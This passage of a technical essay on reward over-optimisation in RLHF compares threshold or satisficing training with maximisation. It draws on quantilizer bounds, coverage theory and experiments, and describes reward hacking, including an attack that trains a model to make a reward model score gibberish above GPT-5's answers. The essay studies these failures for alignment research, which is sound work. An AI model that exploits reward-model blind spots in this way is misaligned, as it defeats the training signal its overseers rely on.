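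Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, and its effect resembled stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

None of this would favour a threshold if the proxy's errors were plain noise. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises linearly with the score, with slope Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, two extra points of score bring one extra point of quality on average. A higher score would always be better on average, so a threshold would only reduce expected quality. The argument for a threshold depends on errors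 that do more damage as the score rises, and the proxy's errors must have been of this kind because the gold scores fell.

Later experiments, which used independent judges instead of a gold model, also found that maximising the reward can make a model worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its responses with those of the starting model. After one pass through the data, the trained model won 0.1 per cent of the comparisons on a chat benchmark, after a correction for length. Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed in similar runs, but Qwen3-4B did not, so the effect depends on the model.

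Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, looked for the cause. They sorted the responses a policy generated during training by whether the reward model's training data supported every token. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold model 75.91 per cent of the time on supported responses and 58.10 per cent of the time on unsupported ones, which is not far above guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

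The rise and fall does not always happen, however. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong, but best-of-n still picks the best response because the ranking is unchanged. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether they favour the outputs that optimisation favours.

### The quantilizer bound

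A threshold can come with a guarantee that doesn't require knowing where the errors lie. Jessica Taylor derived this guarantee at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a kind of agent she named a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. For a language model, the natural base is the reference model. The quantilizer is then the filtered model of the previous section, with the threshold set so that a share q of the reference model's outputs pass.

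Let h(y) be the hidden harm of response y, meaning harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. An accepted response has probability π_ref(y)/q under the quantilizer and a rejected one has probability zero. (If the cut-off falls in the middle of a group of tied responses, the quantilizer takes part of the group.) So for every response

π_q(y) ≤ π_ref(y) / q

Multiplying both sides by h(y) and adding up over all responses gives

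E_q[h] ≤ E_ref[h] / q

If 0.1 per cent of the reference model's outputs are harmful and q is 10 per cent, at most 1 per cent of the quantilizer's outputs are harmful, even if every harmful output lies in the accepted tenth. A policy trained to give only the top-scoring response has no such limit, since that response may be harmful. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep hidden harm this low.

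A KL penalty gives much weaker protection against rare harms, because KL divergence is an average over outputs. The quantilizer in the example lies ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference model. Another policy at the same distance could differ from the reference model only in making the harmful outputs more likely, and would then produce them 43 per cent of the time. Wahi shows that a reward model's average error can grow by at most M√(KL/2) as a policy moves away from its base, where M is the width of the range of possible errors. At 2.3 nats this limit is 1.07M, which rules out nothing because the average error cannot grow by more than M anyway.

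An author of a proposal for risk-averse AI, replying to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Sampling from one is easier. A developer can draw 100 responses from the reference model, score them, and return one of the best ten at random. Each draw has probability π_ref(y) of being response y and at most a one in ten chance of being returned, so the probability of returning y is at most 100 × π_ref(y) × 1/10, or ten times its original probability. This cap holds exactly, but the developer has to generate 100 responses for every one the user sees.

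Best-of-10 obeys the same bound on harm without using a threshold, which is awkward for the view that a threshold is safer. It returns the highest-scoring of ten draws, and since a response must be among those draws to be chosen, none can become more than ten times as likely. The quantilizer does score better for the same risk, with its outputs at the 95th percentile of the reference model's on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. But the protection comes from capping how much more likely any response can become, which either a threshold or a limited search for the maximum can do.

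### Where the guarantee stops

Without an anchor to the reference model, the first inequality fails. Suppose 1,000 responses clear the threshold and the policy spreads evenly over them. Each then has probability 1/1,000, however unlikely it was under the reference model. A harmful response that the reference model would write once in a million times is now a thousand times as likely, and for a rarer response the factor could be a billion. The second step, which adds up the harm, depends on the first inequality, so the guarantee doesn't extend to QEMPO, which has no term for the reference model.

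*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result in its strongest form: if a strategy ever takes an action that the base never takes, its possible loss has no limit. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so the loss usually has a limit, but that limit could be the base's expected loss multiplied by a number with ninety zeros, which is too large to be reassuring.

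A threshold alone doesn't exclude maximising, because the top-scoring response meets any threshold that can be met. MIRI discusses this as the obvious objection to agents that seek only a satisfactory outcome, since such an agent might reach that outcome by building a maximiser. Taylor's answer was to specify how the agent chooses among satisfactory actions. In threshold training, the safe version keeps the reference model's proportions among the responses that meet the threshold, while the doubtful version spreads probability evenly across them.

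Even with an anchor, the guarantee weakens as the threshold rises. Developers usually fix a score rather than a share, so q varies from prompt to prompt. On a hard prompt where one reference response in 1,000 clears the threshold, the multiplier is 1,000, and a harm rate of 0.1 per cent could in principle become 100 per cent. The bound is therefore informative only where the reference model fairly often produces responses that clear the threshold. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, because a system that selects from the top tenth at each of ten successive steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

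The condition that h is never negative also matters. Suppose nine responses in ten carry a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth carries a hidden harm of 9. The average harm is zero, so ten times the average is also zero, but if the accepted tenth is exactly the harmful tenth, every output does 9 units of harm. Carey proves that the quantilizer keeps a guarantee, with a correction for this case, if hidden benefits have a known upper limit, and loses it if they have no limit. The problem doesn't arise for a simple count of unsafe outputs, because a count can't be negative.

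Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game). The base was recordings of human play, and the reward differed from the real goal. The quantilizers beat a reward-maximising agent in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the recordings, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent did substantially better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. These results suggest that avoiding the maximiser's failures is easier than improving on the base. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

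Another argument for a threshold relies on counting and needs no reference model. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, and found that quantilizing can help when high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. If 10 of 1,000 high-scoring states are corrupt, a random choice picks a corrupt one 1 per cent of the time, while a maximiser may choose one every time. This argument would support spreading choices across the accepted responses even without anchoring them to a reference model, provided that only a small fraction of those responses are bad. Nobody has counted the bad responses for real text. Everitt and colleagues also prove that if errors can take any form, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Any case for a threshold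 therefore has to assume something about the errors.

### Training up to the point where the score stops helping

Gao's curves suggest finding the score at which quality peaks and training the model to reach that score and no more. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, where they call the peak a proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a model released in 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

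As training pushed up either reward alone, an evaluation score rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of them differed from the two separate peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the data and set their thresholds at its maximum, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. They then compared ordinary PPO with four methods that apply the thresholds to average reward.

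| Variant | What it pursues | What it asks of each reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exactly the proxy point |
| All-PPO | The highest combined reward | No more than the proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Nothing else | As near the proxy point as possible |

The two variants that stay close to the starting model, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, beat the rest, including PPO with weights chosen from ten trial runs. Moskovitz and colleagues plot the scores on an axis that runs only from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain over PPO is modest. ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO, which went past the proxy point for intent. ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long.

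The choice of threshold mattered a good deal. With thresholds 10 per cent too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With thresholds 10 per cent too high, it gave too little weight to staying close to the starting model and raised the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also lowered the final score.

This supports the threshold view, but perhaps less than it seems. With a single reward, μ-PPO leads to the same policy as ordinary RLHF with a suitable penalty, which follows from Pan and colleagues' proof that RLHF is itself a threshold method. The constraint is a good way to decide where to stop and, with several rewards, how to weight them, but it doesn't produce a new kind of policy. The threshold also has to be in the right place. If the RLHF run used to set QEMPO's threshold went past the proxy point, QEMPO will go past it too.

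The experiment has weaknesses. GPT-2 is tiny and old, and no person judged the outputs. The evaluation score averaged three measures of overlap with the real reply and three of diversity, and Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose these measures to show over-optimisation, not to model human preferences. The most serious weakness is that all their methods need some access to the true objective to find the proxy point. A version that searches for the thresholds within a single run saves computation but still queries that objective during training. This is a nuisance when the objective concerns wording and intent. But a developer who wanted to stop training before it led to dangerous or false outputs that the reward model misses would need a reliable measure of danger or falsehood, and with such a measure the reward model's blind spots would matter much less.

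### Satisficing and saturating rewards

Thresholds can also work without training. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people often pursue one goal hard and need the others only to be acceptable. Its method, SITAlign, applies this idea as the model writes. At each step, it takes ten candidate tokens, estimates how finished responses would score on helpfulness and harmlessness, and favours helpful continuations subject to a minimum expected harmlessness. A KL penalty keeps its choices close to the original model's.

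To justify a minimum score, the researchers took the language model Zephyr-7B's responses to prompts from a safety dataset, scored them on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless. SITAlign then met its harmlessness requirement and, in GPT-4's comparisons, did better on helpfulness by 22.3 per cent than a method that maximises a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the minimum further reduced helpfulness and soon stopped improving harmlessness, as one would expect if the top of the scale carries little information.

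A response can score above the threshold and still be harmful. The figure of "over 90 per cent" means that almost one in ten responses above the threshold could be harmful, and the rival method was rated more harmless. The threshold also applies only to the average score, so individual responses can fall below it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

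Fu and colleagues tested that more directly, with a reward that flattens out as the raw score rises. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the raw score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer the new response to the reference response. A lead of 3 points gives a reward of 0.95 and a lead of 6 points gives 0.998, so PAR acts as a soft threshold above which a higher score adds almost nothing. The table compares PAR with other treatments of the reward in the Gemma2-2B runs described above.

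| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

A fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score also helped, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The clipped reward failed completely, probably because its ceiling rose with the policy's average. Other methods that set a threshold relative to current outputs could fail the same way. In a separate run, two of the researchers judged 200 responses and preferred the PAR model's in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of cases, close to the language-model judge's 68.5 per cent.

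These are the most dramatic results in favour of limiting the reward, but Fu and colleagues are careful about them. PAR hardly improves the best model found during training, but it keeps the model good for longer, so it matters less when training stops. Part of the benefit is also numerical. Very large rewards destabilise the critic, the component of PPO that predicts future reward, and the advantage was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Some of the collapse under raw scores may therefore have come from unstable training rather than from the model exploiting the reward model's blind spots.

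A bounded reward could in principle cap increases in probability as a quantilizer does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the RLHF solution multiplies no response's probability by more than e^(1/β). This limit is about 10 when β is 0.43, but about 10^87 when β is 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used. Their runs show that a ceiling on reward works in practice against general decline, but they don't guarantee anything about rare harms.

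### When the error is already common

All the anchored methods rely on the reference model to keep bad outputs rare. Wahi built an example with five possible outputs to show what happens when one of them is bad and common.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
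| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy has an average true reward of 0.3085. Proxy A overrates d and e, which the base policy seldom produces, while Proxy B overrates the worthless output a, which the base policy produces half the time. Wahi did not test a threshold, but all the values needed to calculate its effect are available. The next table uses a threshold of 0.8.

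| Policy | True reward with proxy A | True reward with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Maximise the proxy | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty with β = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Anchored threshold | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Even spread above the threshold | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The results with proxy A strongly support the threshold view. The anchored threshold reaches a true reward of 0.79, while the KL-penalised policy peaks at about 0.67 on the settings Wahi tried and best-of-n peaks at about 0.68. The position of the threshold matters here too, because a threshold of 0.85 would exclude the best output and true reward would fall to 0.36.

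With proxy B, every anchored method does worse than leaving the model alone. The lowest true reward Wahi reports comes from a restricted family of policies that imitates the effect of rewriting a prompt. True reward drops from 0.3085 to about 0.042, while proxy reward climbs to 0.870. That policy is only 0.44 nats from the base and makes output a no more than 1.8 times as likely, so even a strict limit on movement from the base would have allowed it. A quantilizer with q at 50 per cent does even worse, because output a alone fills the top half and the quantilizer produces nothing else. The bound on harm still holds, but it is twice 50 per cent, or 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out.

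The best reply accepts the arithmetic but denies that such cases are the ones to fear, because a fault in every second output is hard to miss. Someone who reads 100 responses from the reference model before training will see it dozens of times and can correct the reward model. The same reader has a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one output per thousand. Anchoring leaves common faults to ordinary testing and limits the growth of rare ones missed in testing. Even with proxy B, the anchored threshold does better than maximising (0.22 against 0).

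The reply works well for faults that people recognise when they see them. A reader who knows some chemistry, for example, will notice advice to mix bleach and vinegar. The reply is much weaker for a confident false claim that the reference model makes often and that labellers believe, such as the one about mould and vinegar, because a reader may approve the claim every time it appears.

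## The view that spreading out reaches outputs the reward model cannot judge

Keeping the trained model close to the reference model limits how much more common training can make a rare fault. The case against threshold training concerns methods that weaken or remove this constraint to get more varied outputs. It assumes only that the reward model is poor at scoring the kinds of output its labellers seldom saw, not that its highest scores are its least reliable.

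According to this view, a reward model can be unreliable on unfamiliar responses because developers fit it on a narrow sample, usually pairs of responses from a few language models. Its accuracy on that sample is an average, so it can be high even if the model makes large errors on responses that are rare there. A policy that earns a bonus for spreading out gains by moving probability from familiar responses to unfamiliar ones, as long as its reward-model score does not fall too much. Some of the unfamiliar responses are bad but score well by mistake, and the policy comes to produce these regularly.

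A policy trained purely to maximise reward gives up a familiar response only for one that scores higher. A policy also trained for entropy will move towards responses that score just as well, including bad ones that the reward model has failed to mark down.

### Coverage and regret

Theorists measure the mismatch between data and policy with a coverage coefficient. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it as the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in the data:

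C = max π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

The reference model appears here because they assume it wrote the responses the labellers compared. For the four mould answers, C is 1.3 under the ordinary RLHF policy and 5 under the even spread, which raises the probability of the dangerous answer from 5 to 25 per cent.

With only four possible answers, C cannot grow very large. Suppose instead that 1,000 ordinary responses clear the threshold, each with a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model, and that a million odd ones also clear it, each with a probability of one in a trillion. The reference model's other outputs, which together have about 90 per cent of the probability, fall below the threshold.

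| Policy | Coverage coefficient C | Share of odd responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Reference model, filtered by the threshold | 10 | 0.001% |
| Even spread over the accepted set | about 1 million | 99.9% |

Now suppose the reward model is wrong by a full point about every odd response and exactly right about everything else. Its mean squared error on the reference model's outputs is one in a million, which would look superb in any test. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons has an 82 per cent chance of containing no odd response at all. Yet the evenly spread policy writes almost nothing else. In general, the reasoning behind the quantilizer bound, with C in place of 1/q, gives

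E_π[(r − r*)²] ≤ C · E_ref[(r − r*)²]

where r* is the true reward. For the even spread the right-hand side is about 1, and the policy's actual error reaches it. For the filtered model it is one in 100,000.

Song and colleagues turn this kind of inequality into a theorem about regret, the amount by which a trained policy falls short of the best one. If ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs, the regret of RLHF with a KL penalty is at most a constant times C√ε. Here C is the largest ratio that any policy can reach within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, where R is the largest score the reward model can give. As β shrinks, the permitted divergence grows. With no penalty, C is the largest ratio over all possible policies, including one that always outputs the string least likely under the reference model.

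That number is enormous for real text. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million of coming next. A string of 100 tokens that each fall below that threshold has a probability below 10^-600, so C exceeds 10^600.

Anchoring with an ordinary KL penalty can still leave C large. When rewards range over R points, the penalty caps C only at about e^(R/β), which is nearly 500 million for R = 1 and β = 0.05. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a second penalty, based on the average of the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, which lowers the cap to about 1 + R/β, or 21. They also prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy rises in proportion to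 that policy's average ratio. Matching the even spread in the table would therefore take about 100,000 times as many comparisons as matching the filtered model to the same accuracy.

These are upper bounds, so a large C removes the guarantee without showing that the outputs are bad. If the reward model happened to be right about the odd responses, the even spread would do no harm. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the coefficient of the best policy is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data, because the comparisons lack the necessary information.

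Training can also put probability on responses the data do not cover, even without a search for them. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a labeller preferred a to b. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, can fit this comparison perfectly by giving b no probability. The loss is then the same however the policy divides its probability between a and c, so the probability of c can rise from 10 per cent to 50. The paper proposes adding a loss term that makes the policy imitate the preferred responses.

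The offline loss that Pan and colleagues use for QEMPO has the same gap, and it has no reference model to constrain the other responses. Song and colleagues measured the resulting drift in DPO, whose loss includes a reference model. A summarisation model with 1.4 billion parameters ended at a KL divergence of 44.9 from its reference model. When they added a KL penalty computed on the model's own outputs, the divergence fell to 27.1 and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42 to 46 per cent.

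### What the exploitability theorems prove

Another line of theory concerns whether an imperfect reward must mislead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that two reward functions are nearly always hackable. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which at least one function gives every policy the same value. The proof requires the set of policies to include at least one policy together with every small variation of it.

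Policies whose mean score exceeds a threshold form such a set whenever the threshold is below the highest attainable mean. Keeping the mean score above a threshold therefore doesn't rule out reversals. No other use of the score rules them out either, including maximising it with a KL penalty, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one kind of training to another.

It also does not show how much a reversal matters. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.49 and 0, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. One policy always gives the middle response, while another gives the best one 49.5 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise. The first policy has the higher average score under the reward model, 0.5 to 0.495, but the second has the higher average true reward, 0.495 to 0.49. These reward functions count as hackable, although the reversal is too small to matter. If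 no score is wrong by more than M, the gap between two policies whose order reverses cannot exceed M on both scales. That is reassuring only where someone knows M, and nobody knows it outside the data.

Real language models may fall outside the theorem. A model with 8 billion parameters can represent only a small fraction of all the policies over possible texts, and for each of those policies, it can't represent some small variations. For a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model, Skalse and colleagues showed that under a mild condition an imperfect reward can exist that doesn't reverse any pair of policies. A developer's own reward model may not be such a reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also derives a limit on the size of reversals, but only for errors in predicting the results of actions. Over an effective horizon of 10 steps, the limit is roughly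 100 times the largest prediction error. In text generation, adding a given token always produces the same longer text, so there is no result to mispredict, and the errors that matter are in the reward.

One theoretical argument favours spreading out. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that entropy regularisation makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, whereas a maximising policy can jump. If two responses score 1.00 and 1.01, an error of 0.02 can switch a maximising policy entirely from one to the other. A QEMPO policy with λ = 10 gives them 47.5 and 52.5 per cent, so the same error moves only 5 points of probability. With λ = 250, the value in Pan and colleagues' main experiments, the split is 8 to 92, which removes much of the protection. Smoothness limits the effect of small reward errors on any response, but it does not protect against large errors on responses that the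 data never covered.

### Reward models that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere

If training comparisons determined how reward models score unfamiliar responses, models trained on the same comparisons would agree on those scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with T5, a family of small language models. They pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

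The agreement broke down when the models were used to pick the best of 16 candidate responses, with two reward models from different pretraining runs picking different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models lowered their agreement further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Averaging several reward models, or combining their scores cautiously, reduced the damage but did not remove it, because all of them shared some errors. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats that every reward model scored highly. Disagreement between reward models can therefore reveal some errors, but not the ones they all share.

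T5 is old and small, but the same pattern appears in newer work with much larger models. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models whose scores on three standard benchmarks differ by at most 0.6 points. Rewards rose steadily in training with each reward model, but one of the two policies collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks.

Thresholds have an additional problem because they depend on the level of a score, not only on the ranking. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained from the same base, Gemma-2B, on the same data. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the differences were not just shifts of the whole scale. The responses were ordinary benchmark responses that people had preferred. If the ten scores for a response average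 1.5 with that spread, about four of the ten models would reject it at a threshold of 1.0, so whether it is accepted depends partly on a random seed.

### Gibberish with high scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests how far from ordinary text a response can be while a reward model still accepts it. An attack model writes a response, and a fixed rule replaces each token with another, which turns the text into nonsense. The paper uses two such rules. One decodes the token numbers with a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffles the vocabulary at random. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning adjusts the attack model to raise that score, with no KL penalty.

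They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. The main target was a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The second target was a related model built on Qwen3-8B. The table gives mean scores and, in brackets, the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
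|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Gibberish from another model's vocabulary | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Gibberish from a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

When the prompt requested a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one attack produced programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. This output scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The scores were also erratic. With the first rule, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens averaged about 7 on the Llama-based model, but the full 2,048-token responses scored above 30.

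So the accepted set of a leading reward model contains complete nonsense, but it took a deliberate search to find it. The reward model doesn't accept nonsense in general. Random tokens scored badly, and shuffled text averaged −18.15 before the attack model had any training.

If a policy spreads its probability perfectly evenly over every response the reward model accepts, however, even extremely rare errors by the reward model are too many. If five tokens are plausible at each step, there are about 10^70 plausible strings of 100 tokens, out of roughly 10^518 possible strings in Qwen's vocabulary. A reward model that wrongly accepted only one implausible string in 10^400 would still accept about 10^48 implausible strings for every plausible one. The ideal that Pan and colleagues describe, with equal probability for every satisfactory response, therefore makes sense if satisfactory responses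 can be identified perfectly, but if a learned score is used to identify them, the ideal policy would almost certainly write gibberish.

### How much of this space a policy can reach

No training run comes near that ideal. The best reply to the argument is that it confuses the mathematical optimum with what training finds. A policy starts out producing fluent text, and reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the policy has sampled. One pass through the problems in Pan and colleagues' online experiments produced 120,000 responses. In the invented example with a million strange responses, a run of that size has an 11 per cent chance of sampling at least one of them if the policy does not change during training.

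Ordinary updates also discourage exploration. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), rewarding a response tends to make already likely tokens more likely and unsampled tokens less likely. Entropy bonuses often fail to counter this. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports little gain from them in language models and attributes this to the vast number of possible responses, few of which are good.

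But the policy changes during training, and small changes to token probabilities compound because a response's probability is their product. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 20 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes about 80 million times as likely. A response that the model would have written once in a trillion attempts then appears about once in 12,000, often enough for training to sample and reward it.

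Penalties can also spread the policy out. When training penalises a response, it moves probability from the sampled tokens to others, including unlikely ones. An entropy bonus adds to this pressure at every token of a long response. *TRE* (2026) describes the result as a leak into tokens that make no sense in context. If 0.1 per cent of the probability leaks at each step, the chance that a response contains no such token is 37 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 2 per cent at 4,000. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.05 drove the policy to a uniform distribution over tokens.

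This kind of leak is easy to notice, though, because incoherent text usually scores badly and the reward falls as entropy rises. Pan and colleagues saw this happen before they repaired their method. Other researchers have repaired the bonus. *TRE* spreads probability only among tokens that are already plausible under the model, and *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* likewise measures entropy over a reduced set of tokens. Both repairs in effect bring back an anchor at each token. Hu and colleagues instead add a random number to some training prompts and train the model to answer differently for different numbers but confidently for each one.

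The gibberish attack doesn't show that an ordinary policy would also reach high-scoring gibberish. The attack's replacement rule made its model produce nonsense from the first step, and optimizing for the score then raised it from −18 to 44. A policy that starts from fluent text would probably have to pass through low-scoring text to reach such outputs, and a threshold doesn't reward it for raising the score to 44 once it has passed the required level.

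The argument is much stronger for fluent text of kinds the labellers rarely or never saw. Even five plausible tokens at each step allow far more responses than any set of comparisons could cover. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, ordinary reward maximisation already produced a growing share of these unsupported responses, and a bonus for variety pushes the policy further in that direction. The main evidence against the argument is Darling's success with GPT-4o as judge, but a model can be preferred overall and still give a small share of bad responses. A search confined to readable text, as in the earlier attack Adv-RM, is a closer test of what such a policy could find.

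## Where reward model errors lie and what searches above the threshold have found

A policy that stops at "good enough" avoids most of a reward model's errors if they cluster at the very top of its scale, but if they lie throughout the accepted set, a policy that spreads across the set will pick them up. The two views therefore disagree partly about where the errors lie, which researchers can investigate by searching for bad responses that a reward model accepts. The implications of such a search for training also depend on the training method, because the same error does much more damage under some objectives than others.

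### How much the position of an error matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated this damage for policies trained with a KL penalty. They rescale the scores so that the reference model's outputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, which means that a response with a score of 0.9 beats 90 per cent of them. If q(u) is the true quality of responses with score u, the trained policy's average true quality is

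∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

The weight e^(u/β) rises so steeply that, when β is 0.05, a response at the top of the scale counts about 22,000 times as much as one in the middle. A reward model therefore does great harm if it wrongly scores bad responses near the top, while the same mistake in the middle hardly matters. In their calculations, a reward model that correctly ranks the best tenth of responses soon brings the policy close to the best achievable result, even if it misgrades all the others.

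The exponential weight comes from the KL-penalised objective, though, not the reward model. An anchored threshold gives equal weight to every accepted output of the reference model. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference model's outputs are bad in a way that the reward model misses, and all get the same score. The table shows how common they become after training, with β at 0.05 and the threshold at 0.5.

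| Scores of the bad outputs | Maximise the score | KL penalty | Anchored threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 100% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.90 to 0.91 | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0% | 0.001% | 2% |

The comparison slightly favours the threshold policy, because the KL-penalised policy has moved further from the reference model (2.0 nats against 0.7). A threshold of about 0.86 would match that distance and give 7 per cent in the first two rows and 0 per cent in the last. At either threshold, where an error lies above the cut-off makes no difference to the threshold policy, but it does affect the others. The percentages don't apply to an unanchored policy, which doesn't take account of how often the reference model writes a response.

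*Chasing the Tail* assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally bad responses always get the same score. The calculation therefore leaves out an important kind of error, in which a reward model rejects one dangerous answer but accepts an equally bad one because of its friendly tone.

Its experiments do suggest that reward signals are weaker among good responses. They use rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4.1 writes for each prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 also serves as the judge of true quality. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 40.3 per cent of pairs of responses from a capable model, compared with 66.2 per cent of pairs from its weaker base model. Ties count as errors, so a score below 50 per cent does not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. When the researchers refined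 the rubrics by comparing excellent responses, agreement among good responses rose to as much as 49.2 per cent, and over-optimisation began later for medical and financial prompts.

Most of these errors concern the difference between a great answer and an excellent one, which a threshold ignores by design. Ignoring it can be harmful. In one example, two replies about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for mentioning the need for an urgent scan. A threshold policy that wrote both replies equally often would fail to mention the scan half the time.

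Reward models also make large errors on ordinary text. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranked the wrong response higher in 433 pairs from RewardBench, a common test of reward models. The wrong response led by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. A version trained on graded preferences made 282 errors, none larger than 2.5 points, although part of that improvement may come from a narrower scale of scores. With the standard model, raising the threshold by a point or two would not remove the worst errors.

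### A search that steers by disagreement

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, the closest thing to a direct test. Adv-RM trains a policy to write responses that pass one reward model but score very low on another.

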